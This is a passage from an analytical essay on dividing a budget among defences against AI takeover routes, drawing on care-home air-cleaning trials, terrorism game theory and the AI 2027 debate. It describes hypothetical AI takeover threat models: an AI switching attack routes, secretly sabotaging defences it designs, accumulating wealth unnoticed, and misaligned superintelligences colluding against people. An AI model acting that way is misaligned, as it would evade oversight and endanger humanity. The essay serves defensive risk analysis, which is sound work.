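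Ultraviolet light has a similar record. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, fitted lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in six-week periods over about two years. Infections were 9% lower with the lamps on, but the confidence interval ran from a 23% fall to a 9% rise. A second analysis, which followed the running total of cases over the whole study, found 12.2% fewer infections a week, a statistically significant difference. The researchers chose this method only after the pandemic forced them to extend the trial, so its result deserves less weight than the main one.

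Other studies are inconclusive. The review *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* describes a comparison of 81 nursing homes before and after they installed ultraviolet purifiers in their air conditioning. COVID-19 cases fell by 1.69 per 1,000 residents a week, which could easily have been due to chance, and deaths did not change. A Danish trial of far-UVC, *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, linked the lamps to fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. But it did not assign homes at random, and homes with lamps only in common rooms did better than homes that also had them in bedrooms. If the lamps caused the improvement, the homes with more lamps should normally have done better.

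A French trial could give a clearer answer. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes its design, which puts 848 devices in the shared areas of 12 nursing homes over two winters, the second ending in April 2026. Hidden filters block the ultraviolet light in some devices, so neither staff nor residents can tell which ones work. The Australian and English trials lacked this safeguard, and staff who know a home has new equipment may report coughs differently.

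These results give a rough estimate of k. If equipping one care home counts as one unit of effort, a 9% fall in infections gives k = −ln(0.91), or about 0.09. The interval in the Australian trial runs from slightly below zero to 0.26, so the 0.2 assumed in the worked example is towards the optimistic end. Tractability can be compared across fields only if a unit of effort costs the same in each, and no trial has compared air cleaning with patching software on that basis.

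Care homes may also be a poor guide to an engineered pandemic. Staff wash, dress and feed residents at close range, where a filter across the room can do little. In an office or a school, a larger share of infection may come from air that people share at a distance. A small reduction in transmission can also have a large or a negligible effect, depending on how fast the disease spreads. In the standard textbook model, the share of people who eventually catch a disease, z, satisfies:

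z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

R is the average number of people each case infects at the start of an outbreak. If R is 1.2, about 31% of people eventually catch the disease, and a 9% cut in transmission lowers that to about 16%. If R is 3, the same cut only lowers it from 94% to 92%. Clean air would therefore help much more alongside masks, vaccines or distancing, which also lower R, than alone, so its tractability depends on what else is in the portfolio.

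Early detection gives people more time to respond. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner lets the response begin with one-eighth as many cases. That benefit is lost if officials spend the 12 days debating whether the alarm is real, and early detection would gain less time if an attacker released a pathogen in many cities at once. Funders of detection should therefore ask who will act on the result and what vaccines or protective equipment they will have ready.

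### Remedies for gradual disempowerment

Nobody has run a trial of a defence against gradual disempowerment, so any value of k for such a defence is a judgement. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, although they believed people could intervene. They proposed four kinds of remedy: measuring the problem, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and working out how to keep a whole society of humans and AI systems serving human interests.

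"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking the share of economic output that goes to AI, separately from the shares that go to labour and other capital, as well as how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how complicated laws have become. These measurements could show that people were losing influence while wages and growth still looked healthy. They would lower the risk only if they led to other remedies before the companies and officials that benefit from automation became too powerful to regulate.

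Limits on AI could include rules that reserve critical decisions for people, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue that pay for human work in important fields. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps" and identify two weaknesses. The limits reduce the wealth that AI could create, and the larger the reduction, the harder companies will try to evade them. They also work poorly if only some countries adopt them, because the strongest economies may then be the ones where people have the least power. In the formula's terms, k is probably small for one country acting alone and larger for many acting together, so small budgets would probably achieve little.

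The third group of remedies would make people better at steering institutions. It includes faster and more representative democratic procedures, a requirement that people can understand what AI systems produce in fields such as law, and AI "delegates" that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. These could reduce output less than a ban would, so companies might resist them less. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct control is always better, because a state that followed public opinion more closely would also be easier to capture through AI systems that shape that opinion.

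The fourth kind is a research programme that doesn't yet have a clear goal. Kulveit and colleagues say there is no compelling picture of how very capable AI could be used throughout the economy and government while people kept meaningful influence. Money spent on this research might produce nothing for years, or it might produce the idea that makes the other remedies work.

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist and Nobel laureate Roger Myerson divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the COVID-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. He argues that motors replaced human muscle, while the telegraph and its successors made human brains more useful. The result was a large educated middle class, which may have helped democracy to spread. AI threatens networkers' jobs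 in particular, because it can learn to do any job that consists of receiving and sending information. Large organisations could then grow larger while fewer people direct them.

Myerson would tax AI and spend the revenue on education, since people have less reason to pay for training when employers can use a machine instead. He also wants to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. In *How to Defend Democracy in America* (2026), he traces this idea to the Declaration of Independence, which he reads as requiring governments to have the consent of locally elected legislatures.

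Myerson's two remedies differ in how well they would survive the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A tax on AI makes a country's companies less competitive unless other countries do the same. Better education would help people take part in public life, but it wouldn't restore their bargaining power if AI could still do their jobs more cheaply. Local legislatures cost little, and companies have less to gain by evading them. They may also suit the economy he expects, because caretakers work where they live and a town would still depend on them after its office jobs had gone.

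However, a town council has very little power over a company that runs its AI from another continent. Capable robots could replace the caretakers too. Myerson himself is cautious about the historical link between the middle class and democracy, which is a correlation. His proposals are better specified than most and could begin without a treaty, but nobody has measured how much human influence they would preserve.

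Even without trials, a funder can work out the value of knowing how well a defence works. In the worked example, suppose k for gradual disempowerment is equally likely to be 0, meaning nothing works, or 0.1. Without knowing which, the funder should spend about 1.5 units on it, leaving an expected residual risk of 0.679. If the funder could learn the true value first, the risk would be 0.684 if k is 0 and 0.607 if k is 0.1, an average of 0.645. It would be worth giving up as much as 1.3 of the 10 units to find out. Real research would be worth less because its answer would be less certain, but the calculation is a fair reason to pay for pilot projects and historical studies before a large programme.

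Such a pilot could measure whether people gained any real control. A funder might help some towns strengthen their councils, then after a few years compare them with similar towns on how often the councils changed a decision about automation. The pilot would not show whether the effect would last once AI had replaced most workers.

### How bad disempowerment would be

The worked example treats every route as equally bad, and many people would reject that. Kulveit and colleagues object even to the comfortable version of gradual disempowerment. They count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, and they also think extinction could follow.

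Some people who want to automate work faster object to AI systems seizing power by force, but think a peaceful transfer could be good or at least neutral if AI systems gained legal rights and came to run society through trade and contracts. They expect AI to create enough wealth that everyone could live on welfare payments, investments, charity or wages from jobs where customers prefer a human. Critics answer that AI systems could lawfully buy up farmland or water until people could no longer afford to eat. Defenders of a peaceful transfer can agree that this would be terrible and still think it unlikely.

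The two sides therefore make different predictions about whether people without economic power would stay well fed, and they also disagree about values. One side thinks people lose something essential when they live comfortably but decide nothing. The other side doesn't, or thinks the gains make up for it.

The table shows how this changes the best amount of effort to put into preventing gradual disempowerment in the worked example. A loss of 1 means gradual disempowerment is as bad as a violent takeover.

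| Loss from gradual disempowerment | k = 0.05 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as bad as a violent takeover) | 2.0 units | 5.0 units | 5.6 units |
| 0.5 (half as bad) | 0 | 1.5 units | 3.3 units |
| 0 (neutral) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With k at 0.05, preventing gradual disempowerment gets no resources once its loss falls below about 0.74. Someone who considers a peaceful transfer good would give it a negative loss, so any effort to prevent it would make their score worse. Because the formula multiplies p by L, halving a route's loss has the same effect as halving its probability and leaving the other routes unchanged. Two funders could therefore choose the same portfolio for different reasons, one because they think gradual disempowerment is unlikely and the other because they think it is tolerable.

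A funder who is unsure about the values can average the losses, so someone who gives equal weight to 0 and 1 would use 0.5. This is valid for L because the residual risk rises linearly with L, although philosophers dispute whether moral views should be averaged like forecasts. Averaging doesn't work for k. In the case where k was equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, a funder using the average of 0.05 would have spent 2 units, when the best amount was 1.5.

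Someone who sees nothing wrong with a comfortable loss of control may still have reason to defend against gradual disempowerment. Suppose they think it would end in mass poverty or death, as bad as a violent takeover, in 40% of cases and be harmless in the rest. The average loss is 0.4, which justifies about 0.4 units of effort if k is 0.1. But that effort should go to different defences. Public wealth funds and guaranteed access to food and housing would reduce the harm this person fears. Stronger local legislatures would matter to them only as a way of protecting those guarantees, whereas Kulveit and colleagues value keeping people in charge for its own sake.

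## How to score defences when the attacker can change route

The scoring formula treats the probability of each route as fixed. That works for a flood, which doesn't change course to avoid defences. But an AI that meant to take over could look at the defences and choose another route, such as hacking if people were well prepared for a pathogen. A score that ignores this substitution can greatly overstate how useful a defence is.

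In the running example, biological attack and cyberattack each account for a quarter of the total risk and have a tractability (k) of 0.2. Gradual disempowerment accounts for the other half and has a k of 0.05. Putting all 10 units of effort into biological defence appears to cut the total risk from 1 to 0.784, because the risk from biological attack falls from 0.25 to 0.034. But if the AI that would have released a pathogen hacks instead, and hacking works just as well, the total risk is still 1.

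### Lessons from terrorism research

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government had to divide its defence money among many possible targets. The Department of Homeland Security relied on the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. These match the three terms of the scoring formula, so objections to one formula mostly apply to the other.

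*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) lists several problems with that formula. It ignores correlations among its three terms, the risks it gives for separate targets can't simply be added together, and its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. Ranking targets by score also doesn't show how to divide a budget. The scoring formula used here avoids the budgeting problem because it compares what one more unit of effort would achieve on each route. Correlation is still a problem, since lowering the vulnerability of one route can raise the threat on another.

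Cox recommends a two-level model instead. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible set of defences, then picks the set that does best against the response it would provoke. The model assumes the defender knows roughly what the attacker wants and can do, which is a strong assumption when the attacker is an AI more capable than the defenders.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) show that a forecast can become wrong because the attacker learns of it. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. It chooses the third, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen. A different attacker might try whatever the experts consider most likely to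 succeed, and then any ranking would come true, even a random one. An AI trained on published forecasts of takeover could use them in either way.

Keeping the forecast secret doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can learn things that the defender doesn't know. In another example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each attack to 200,000. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, it switches to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn very little, defending only against B is better. An AI that could rehearse its plans in simulation would probably be a well-informed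 attacker.

Records of past attacks can also mislead, because a route's success rate depends partly on the skill of the attackers who chose it. Brown and Cox invent a history in which A succeeded in 46% of attempts and B in only 11%, but nearly all the elite attackers had chosen A. Those rates alone therefore don't show that the defences against A should be strengthened.

| Attackers | Success of A | Success of B |
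|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All | 46% | 11% |

For both groups, B is about twice as likely to work. Better defences against A would push attackers towards B and roughly double their success rate. Evidence about AI could mislead in the same way. If the most capable systems had mostly attempted hacking, hacking would look like the weakest point even if it wasn't.

### How to divide a budget against a strategic attacker

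Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, works out the defender's best division of a budget in four settings. In the baseline, guarding one site has no effect on any other. In the second setting, the defender can also pay for border security or intelligence, which protects every site if it succeeds. The third combines deliberate and accidental threats, such as bioterrorism and natural outbreaks of disease. In the fourth, the defender doesn't know which targets the terrorists prefer. A funder of defences against AI takeover faces the complications of the last three settings at once.

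The companion paper *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006) concludes that the US government's method at the time did not treat terrorists as fully strategic, and so could misallocate a lot of money. It separates efforts to disrupt a plot already under way from long-term work, such as strengthening buildings, which attackers have time to adjust to. Most of d/acc is long-term and public, so an AI would have years to study it.

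*Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) examines a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker then chooses a site. The defender does best by making the attacker's best option worth as little as possible to the attacker, even if the two sides value the sites differently.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) gives the clearest contrast between defending against accidents and defending against a strategic attacker. In its model, each unit of defence lowers the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The best policy against chance events is to concentrate money on the sites where it has the most impact, whereas the best policy against a strategic attacker is to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy divides money in proportion to risk, which is the common practice.

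Suppose an attack would do $10 million of damage at one port and $6 million at another, and each unit of defence at a port lowers the damage there by $1 million. A defender with six units who faces a deliberate attacker should put five at the first port and one at the second, which leaves the damage at $5 million for either port. If the danger is instead a storm that is twice as likely to hit the second port, the defender should put all six units there.

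Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, assume the two sides choose at the same time, so the attacker doesn't see the defences first. The best plan still leaves equal damage at every site that gets money. A larger budget never requires taking defences away from a site when there is only one kind of resource, but it sometimes does when there are two. A funder who expects more money later may therefore regret today's commitments.

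### The running example with a strategic attacker

An AI might also take over without attacking, by accumulating wealth and influence until nobody could stop it. Suppose all the risk comes from one deliberate AI that can choose between a pathogen, hacking and economic accumulation. Suppose also that all three routes work equally well when undefended, and that k for economic accumulation is 0.05. Spending 5 units each on biological and cyber defences then leaves the risk at 1.0, because the AI takes the economic route.

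The best plan makes all three routes equally hard. If biology and cyber each get *a* units and the economic route gets *g*, this requires 0.2*a* = 0.05*g*, so *g* is four times *a*. Of the 10 units in the budget, biology and cyber therefore get about 1.7 each and the economic route gets about 6.7. The AI's chance of success falls to exp(−0.2 × 1.67), or 0.717, whichever route it takes.

There is a shortcut for any number of routes that work equally well when undefended:

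lowest possible risk = exp(−budget ÷ sum of 1/k over all routes)

Here the sum is 5 + 5 + 20, or 30, and exp(−10/30) is 0.717. The economic route accounts for two-thirds of the sum and should get two-thirds of the budget. This reverses the advice for fixed probabilities, where a k of 0.05 was a reason to spend only about 2 units on gradual disempowerment. When an attacker can choose, the route hardest to defend needs the most effort, because neglecting it makes the rest of the spending useless.

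The result depends heavily on assuming that the routes work equally well. The economic route might work less well, because accumulating wealth takes years, during which people could change the law or switch the AI off. If it would succeed only 60% as often as an undefended attack, the best amount of effort to put into defending against it falls from 6.7 to 3.3 units, and the remaining risk falls to 0.51.

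### Risks with no attacker

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, happens without a plan, so no attacker chooses a new route when people block one. An evaluator can therefore use fixed probabilities for it. Individual companies may still dodge a rule, for example by moving their AI to a country that doesn't tax it, but the evaluator can allow for this by giving the rule a lower k.

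But a funder may not be able to tell whether a slow economic takeover is unplanned or the work of one AI. The table shows how much risk remains under four ways of dividing the budget. In the two middle columns, half the risk is unplanned disempowerment, and in the last column, all of it comes from one deliberate AI.

| Units on biology, cyber and the economic route | AI never switches | AI switches between pathogen and hacking | AI can also choose economic accumulation |
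|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.784 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 1.0 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.905 |
| 1.7, 1.7, 6.7 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.717 |

The 4, 4, 2 split is best for fixed probabilities, and it still works when the AI can switch between the two attacks only because the example makes them identical. Suppose forecasters instead assign 40% of the total risk to biological attack and 10% to cyberattack. The formula then allocates about 6.7 units to biology, none to cyber and 3.3 to gradual disempowerment, with a predicted risk of 0.629. If the AI can switch, it will choose the undefended cyberattack, and the actual risk is 0.923.

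A funder who plans for a deliberate accumulator when the process is really unplanned ends up with 0.717 instead of 0.677. The opposite mistake leaves 0.905 instead of 0.717, which is nearly five times as costly. (Both comparisons assume that the same measures work against planned and unplanned economic takeover, which is only partly true.)

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, found a similar asymmetry with more realistic numbers. They used estimated property losses for 47 US urban areas and the $675 million the government gave those areas for security in 2004. In their model, an attack's chance of success falls exponentially with spending, as in the scoring formula. With some probability, the attacker is strategic: it sees the defences and strikes where the expected loss is greatest. Otherwise, it chooses targets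 with fixed probabilities.

With the 2004 budget, planning for a strategic attacker was the safer choice unless the chance of a non-strategic one exceeded a threshold. That threshold was at least 73% in every case they plotted and stayed above 58% when they varied the budget, though they acknowledge that it could fall below 50% in extreme cases. The model also assumes that the attacker and the government value each city equally, and that the government hides nothing.

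When a strategic attacker has many options, accidental risks can also become more worthwhile to address. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, give an example in which a defender with a single target should protect it only against terrorism. If there is a second target that the attacker values more, the defender should protect the first against natural disaster instead. Guarding many targets against terrorists works poorly because terrorists can always switch to a less defended one.

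The same thing happens in the running example if gradual disempowerment, which is unplanned, still carries half the risk. With two kinds of attack, each with a k of 0.2, the best amount of effort to put into preventing gradual disempowerment is about 2 units. With four kinds of attack it is 5 units, and with eight it is the whole budget. A funder who thinks a hostile AI would have many good options therefore has a reason to work on preventing gradual disempowerment, even if they think it is no more likely than before.

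### The exchange over AI 2027

In July 2025, Buterin and an *AI 2027* co-author argued over whether defences could change the scenario's worst ending. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the world by mid-2030. It releases a dozen slow-acting pathogens, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones then kill the few survivors.

Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.

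Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing and quarantine by three, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together they would cut it 18-fold. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would then infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. In the air-cleaning trials in care homes, however, infections fell by only 9%, which corresponds roughly to a factor of 1.1. With that figure in place of four, each case would still infect about three people. Buterin has far better equipment in mind than those homes had, but nobody has yet shown that it would cut spread by a factor of four.

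He expects defenders to win against hackers in the long run. If everyone has good bug-finding AI, developers can find the flaws in critical software before they release it. He acknowledges that many security experts are less optimistic. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have a local AI that is loyal to them and checks what they see and hear. This AI could be somewhat weaker than the persuader and still help. If time is short, he would start with politicians, officials and programmers, since their decisions matter most.

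Buterin says these defences work only if Consensus-1 does not control every local security force, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Biological defences therefore depend on the other kinds of defence, because an AI that controlled the police could have the filters switched off.

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the discussion, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of. In the model, this is an extra route with no defence. If that route would succeed with probability 0.8, the total risk can't fall below 0.8, so lowering the success probability of the three listed routes below 0.8 wastes effort. Getting all three down to 0.8 takes about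 6.7 of the 10 units.

Demski's other objection was that AI would be developing the defences. If all the best systems belonged to one coalition, they could produce a poor version of a crucial defence or not produce it at all. Having more companies might not prevent this, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

Kokotajlo made much the same case. He agreed that careful preparation by a friendly AI could block any particular attack, but expected no such AI to exist by then, because he thought the leading company would already have bought, merged with or outcompeted its rivals. He thought a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, and that making an AI trustworthy would put its developer more than three months behind. He also pointed out that surviving an attack is not the same as winning, since France could have a power grid that nobody can hack and still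 lose to an army of robots.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, was more hopeful. He thought a six-month lag might not matter, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. This is a good argument against the claim that a small lead decides everything, but slow construction also delays defensive filters and sensors.

Davidson also thought that people might notice sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts found, the company would have evidence against the AI and could train the behaviour away. Davidson doubted that a company would go to this much trouble. The test also can't reveal an omission that no expert would notice.

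Kokotajlo replied with a comparison to OpenAI. Many people want it to limit its own power, and outside experts could easily list useful reforms that it hasn't made, but they don't agree that the omissions prove bad intent. A hostile AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, answered that a company has much more power over its own AI than the public has over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior staff.

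Finnveden was pessimistic about a world with several misaligned superintelligences, which he thought would cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans. He argued that one defector could expose the rest, and that AI systems plotting to break the law would have less reason to trust each other than to trust people, who can make credible promises through courts and contracts. Finnveden supported offering AI systems deals to side with humans, but thought people would probably fail to make a generous enough offer even if it would save them. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AI systems would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not be.

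Kokotajlo and Buterin ended the discussion closer than they first appeared. Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, that defences have a better chance if AI develops more slowly, and that building one dominant AI is dangerous. Buterin had already written that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of the others. They disagree mainly about whether a capable AI that people can trust would exist outside the leading coalition, and better filters won't settle that question.

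Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more practical doubt. If defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead of harmful AI, he asked, why had nobody built an AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots encourage? His example shows that a defence can be technically possible and still not arrive before the harm, though one missing product doesn't show that defenders will always be late.

### Defences that fail together

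Demski's point about sabotage also affects the scoring. Suppose three layers protect people from a pathogen, and each has a 20% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the same AI designed all of them and there is a 20% chance that it sabotaged them, all three fail 20% of the time, which is 25 times as often. An evaluator who multiplied the separate failure rates would greatly underestimate that risk.

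The effect reverses when each defence guards a different route and the AI needs only one opening. Three independent defences that each fail 20% of the time leave at least one opening in 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³). If they all fail together, there is an opening in only 20% of cases. But a hostile AI would choose which defences to sabotage. It would need to spoil only one, and could do the other two well enough to earn people's trust.

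Defences need separate scores for how well they work and for who can check them. A person with a particle counter can test an air filter without trusting whoever designed it. A program that detects manipulation is much harder to test, because it may manipulate the people judging it. Using AI systems from different companies helps only if they don't share faults, and similar training makes shared faults more likely.

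### When partial coverage still helps

Free switching is the worst case for a defender. In practice, an AI that has spent a year preparing a pathogen may have to recruit new helpers or steal other tools before it can attack by hacking. Suppose this gives people a 30% chance of catching it. Spending all 10 units on biology then leaves a total risk of 0.925, compared with 0.784 if the AI can't switch and 1.0 if it can switch freely.

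Delay can help even if the chance of discovery each month is small. If people have a 5% chance each month of uncovering the plan, making the AI wait another year gives them a 46% chance of uncovering it in that time (1 − 0.95^12). This assumes that somebody is looking and can shut the AI down.

The AI may also lack the abilities another route requires. If half of the AI systems that would have used a pathogen can't hack well enough to take over, the same spending on biology lowers total risk to about 0.89. This benefit may not last, since later systems may have the missing skill. Human plotters are more likely to have lasting gaps in their abilities, unless their AI fills them.

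A defence that only partly works might still prevent the attempt. Buterin argues that an AI which already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure could deter it. For example, an AI that expects to get 60% of what it wants by behaving would not risk losing everything on an attack with a 50% chance of success. But it might keep behaving while it slowly accumulated power, so the defence would have changed the route without removing the danger. Zhuang and Bier found that stronger defences can also lead an attacker to put in more effort, to make up for its lower chance of success.

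Biological defence has some value even if every hostile AI switches away from it, because natural outbreaks don't. Powell's third setting covers this combination.

The best defence against substitution is one that blocks several routes at once. In the example with three routes and a deliberate AI, the separate defences together act like a single defence with a k of 1/30, or about 0.033. A shared defence with a k of 0.05 would leave a risk of 0.607 if it got all 10 units, compared with 0.717 for the best set of separate defences. The advantage of a shared defence grows with each new route. Zhuang and Bier doubt the value of guarding many targets, but they make an exception for intelligence and border security because these protect many targets at once.

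Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, compare terrorists' capacity to a stock of pollution, and argue that governments should reduce the stock and slow the flow of new capacity. For AI, the stock would include computing power, money and running copies of the system. Buterin's proposal for chips that stop working without weekly signatures would reduce this stock, whether the AI was planning a pathogen, a cyberattack or a business empire. Better methods for detecting a misaligned AI before anyone deploys it would also obstruct every route in which an AI deliberately takes over, though not a coup by people using an obedient AI.

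A shared defence also means that an AI that forged the signatures or corrupted the people who issue them would escape the limit on every route at once. If there is a 20% chance of this and the risk is otherwise 0.607, the expected risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.607 = 0.686, only slightly lower than the 0.717 from separate defences. At a 28% chance, the shared defence is no better than separate ones.

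## How to choose a portfolio when experts' probabilities conflict

The scoring formula needs one set of probabilities, but experts supply several. In the running example, the published starting points of 36% and 59% for gradual disempowerment lead to different portfolios when probabilities are fixed and that route's tractability (k) is 0.05. A funder can combine the estimates into one set (pooling), or keep them separate and look for a portfolio that does reasonably well whoever turns out to be right.

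### Ways to pool

The simplest method is to average the experts' probabilities. If one expert gives a route 1% and another gives it 10%, the average is 5.5%. A second method is to take the median, which is the middle estimate when all of them are ranked from lowest to highest. A third is to take the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The evaluator multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. For the same two experts, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, which combine to roughly 1 to 30, or 3.2%.

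The average and the geometric mean of odds are close when everyone gives moderate probabilities, but diverge when someone gives an extreme one. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%. If the second expert changes to 0.01%, the average stays at about 5%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. Supporters of the geometric mean see this sensitivity as an advantage, because an expert who gives a very low number may know something the other doesn't. They also point out that if experts agree on how strongly a new piece of evidence counts, the geometric mean, unlike the average, gives the same answer whether they update before or after pooling.

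The geometric mean also has a slightly better record. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.116, against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the average. All three methods gave more weight to recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130, so favouring recent forecasts improved the score more than the choice of pooling method did. The 36% for gradual disempowerment comes from a 2020 survey, and views have changed a good deal since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact even in just the nine months to spring 2026.

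*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. An evaluator can rescale the figures to add up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two separately. This is unwelcome because the list of routes already affects experts' estimates. Plain averages always add up to 100% if each expert's probabilities do. The average is also exactly right if one expert has a good model, the others add no information, and nobody knows which expert has the good model.

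A commenter on that essay offered a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. The geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million, and the median is 1 in 100 million regardless of the tenth person's estimate.

The median is attractive mainly because it ignores outliers, but this means the medians for a list of routes may not add up to 100%. In the 2020 survey, the medians for the six options add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%. The median can also leave out a minority view. If two experts give gradual disempowerment 20% and a third gives it 80%, the median is 20%, and it would still be 20% if the third expert said 99%.

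All three methods go wrong when experts have independent evidence. If two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, someone who knows both pieces should estimate 10%, which is lower than either expert's estimate. Specialists in AI takeover have probably read many of the same arguments, so their agreement should count for less than if their evidence were independent.

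For takeover routes, the average of the experts' probabilities seems the best default. The Metaculus questions were about single events, on which people often have different information. Disagreements about how AI might take over seem to come more from incompatible views of the future, which is when averaging makes sense.

Even so, averaging experts' probabilities can produce a view that none of them holds. Suppose camp 1 gives biological attack 40%, cyberattack 40% and gradual disempowerment 20%, while camp 2 gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. The averages are 25%, 25% and 50%, the same as in the running example, where the best split is about 4 units on biology, 4 on cyber and 2 on gradual disempowerment. But camp 1 would spend nothing on gradual disempowerment, and camp 2 would spend everything on it. A funder who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right can still use the average, but should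 remember that one of the camps is badly wrong.

The best portfolio also depends on how we combine the experts' probabilities. Taking the geometric mean of their odds and then rescaling gives gradual disempowerment a probability of 54% and raises the best effort against it from 2.0 to 3.1 units. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead, and then rescaling, brings the probability back to 50%.

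### Do track records justify unequal weights?

An evaluator might give more weight to people who have forecast AI well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as those that carry a Millennium Prize was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

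Forecasters have looked better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 40.7%. But the same forecasters' median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered both short-run and long-run questions, so we can compare their short-run accuracy with their long-run beliefs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI's scores on tests and its results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

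The four questions are not independent evidence in the experts' favour, because all four largely tested whether people expected AI to improve quickly. Treating them as independent, by dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each question and multiplying the four ratios, gives odds of about 65 to 1 for the experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts were further off than superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen and on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

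The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Selecting the participants with the best short-run scores would not have favoured any particular part of that range.

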